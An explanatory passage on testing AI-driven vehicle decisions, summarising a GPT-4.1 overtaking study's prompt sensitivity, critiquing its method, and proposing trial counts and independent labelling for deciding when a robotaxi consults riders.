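The researchers tested three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the case of the slow cyclist at the double line from the earlier expert interviews. Without a list of human reasons, the models stayed behind the cyclist in every run. The researchers then added the 13 categories of reasons from those interviews and always put avoiding physical harm first. With this list, the full model overtook in 20 of 30 runs, and in all 30 when the prompt also told it to reason step by step or to compare the two manoeuvres. The smallest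 model never overtook in more than 11 of 30 runs.

In the second stage, the researchers kept the full model and the prompt that compared the manoeuvres, and added an oncoming vehicle. They tested 120 combinations of five factors, running each 30 times. They then used a statistical model to estimate each factor's effect on the probability of overtaking, from a baseline of 12.4%.

| Change from the baseline | Estimated probability of overtaking |
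|---|---|
| Time to collision with the oncoming vehicle rises from 1.7 to 8.5 seconds | 74.3% |
| Another vehicle is waiting behind | 34.9% |
| The car has followed the cyclist for 24 seconds instead of 12 | 11.9% (no significant effect) |
| The passenger is in a hurry | 5.6% |
| The model may write only a few sentences of explanation | 0.2% |

The first result is reassuring, but the last two are not. A hurried passenger made the model more cautious, which the researchers had not expected. The length of the explanation had a large effect, although it has nothing to do with the traffic. In an earlier test with an oncoming vehicle 8.5 seconds away, the model overtook in 93% of runs when it could write freely and in none when it had to be brief. When it could write freely on an empty road, it overtook less often, in 77% of runs.

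The study's standard for a good decision is also doubtful. Suryana and colleagues treat overtaking as what a clear majority of experts recommended, but only some of the experts had volunteered a recommendation, and they were looking at an empty opposite lane. The high overtaking rates also partly reflect the researchers' choice of the prompt that led to the most overtaking. They refer to reasons causally influencing decisions in the abstract, but claim only systematic associations in the discussion. The experiment shows that changing the prompt changes the output, but not that the model weighs the reasons as a person would.

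The method would transfer well to the blocked bay. A tester could give the model three possible decisions (stop short, circle or ask), with and without a written list of reasons for consulting riders. The tester would then change one circumstance at a time and compare the result with a direction written down beforehand:

- If the rider has a heavy suitcase and the car was about to stop short, it should ask more often.
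- If only six seconds remain, it should ask less often.
- If the van's driver is getting in to leave, it should ask less often.
- If the tester rewords the prompt or limits the explanation, nothing should change.

The tests should also measure how long the model takes to decide whether to ask. In CARE-Drive, the model took 17 to 20 seconds when it could write freely and about five when it had to be brief. If the car detects the van 24 seconds before the kerb option closes, it cannot spend 18 seconds on that decision, because only six would remain to ask, get an answer and act on it.

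### How many trials are enough

Suppose the company wants to show that its cars miss fewer than 1% of the consultations they should hold. If the true miss rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no miss in n independent trials would be 0.99 to the power of n. For 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The company therefore needs 299 trials without a single miss. If it allows one miss, it needs 473.

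Only cases in which the car should have asked count towards the 299. If the car should ask at 30% of blocked bays, the company needs about 1,000 blocked bays. If one trip in 50 ends at a blocked bay, that means about 50,000 ordinary trips, so the company has good reason to block bays on purpose. To make the same claim about wheelchair users, it needs 299 such cases with wheelchair users.

The trials must also be independent. Running one simulated scene 299 times with software that always responds the same way gives no more information than running it once. Thirty riders taking ten rides each don't provide 300 independent trials either, because a rider who understands the question the first time will probably understand it again.

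A good car can easily fail this test. If its true miss rate is 0.5%, half the permitted rate, it has a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a miss. At 0.1% the chance is 74%. The company should decide the number of trials in advance, since otherwise it could keep testing until it got a long enough run of successes by luck. After a software update that changes when the car asks, the company has to test again.

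### Who decides what counts as a miss

All of these calculations depend on someone deciding in which cases the car should have asked. If the company decides this alone, it can choose a standard under which its cars have no misses. With the invented losses used earlier, an answer about the bay is never worth more than about 2.29 units. If the company sets the loss from asking at 2.3 units, its cars should never ask by that standard, so its miss rate will be zero.

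Riders know best whether the stop suited them, but they judge it after the walk. Suppose there is good evidence that 95% of riders at a certain stop are happy to walk, so the car doesn't ask, and the rider turns out to have a sprained ankle. The rider will reasonably say that the car should have asked, and the engineers can reply that it had no information about the ankle. The company should count such cases separately, because the remedy is to give riders an easy way to mention an injury before the trip rather than to change the cut-off for asking.

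It would be fairer for a regulator or the city to agree the cost values with the company before the test, with advice from disabled riders, who have the most to lose from a bad stop. Several people who don't know what the car did could then label each case from the information available at the time. At least one of them should have experience of access needs, because a non-disabled engineer may not see why a high kerb matters.

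The labellers will sometimes disagree, and the company should publish how often. If they disagree about one case in ten, a claimed miss rate below 1% depends more on whose labels the company used than on how the car behaved.
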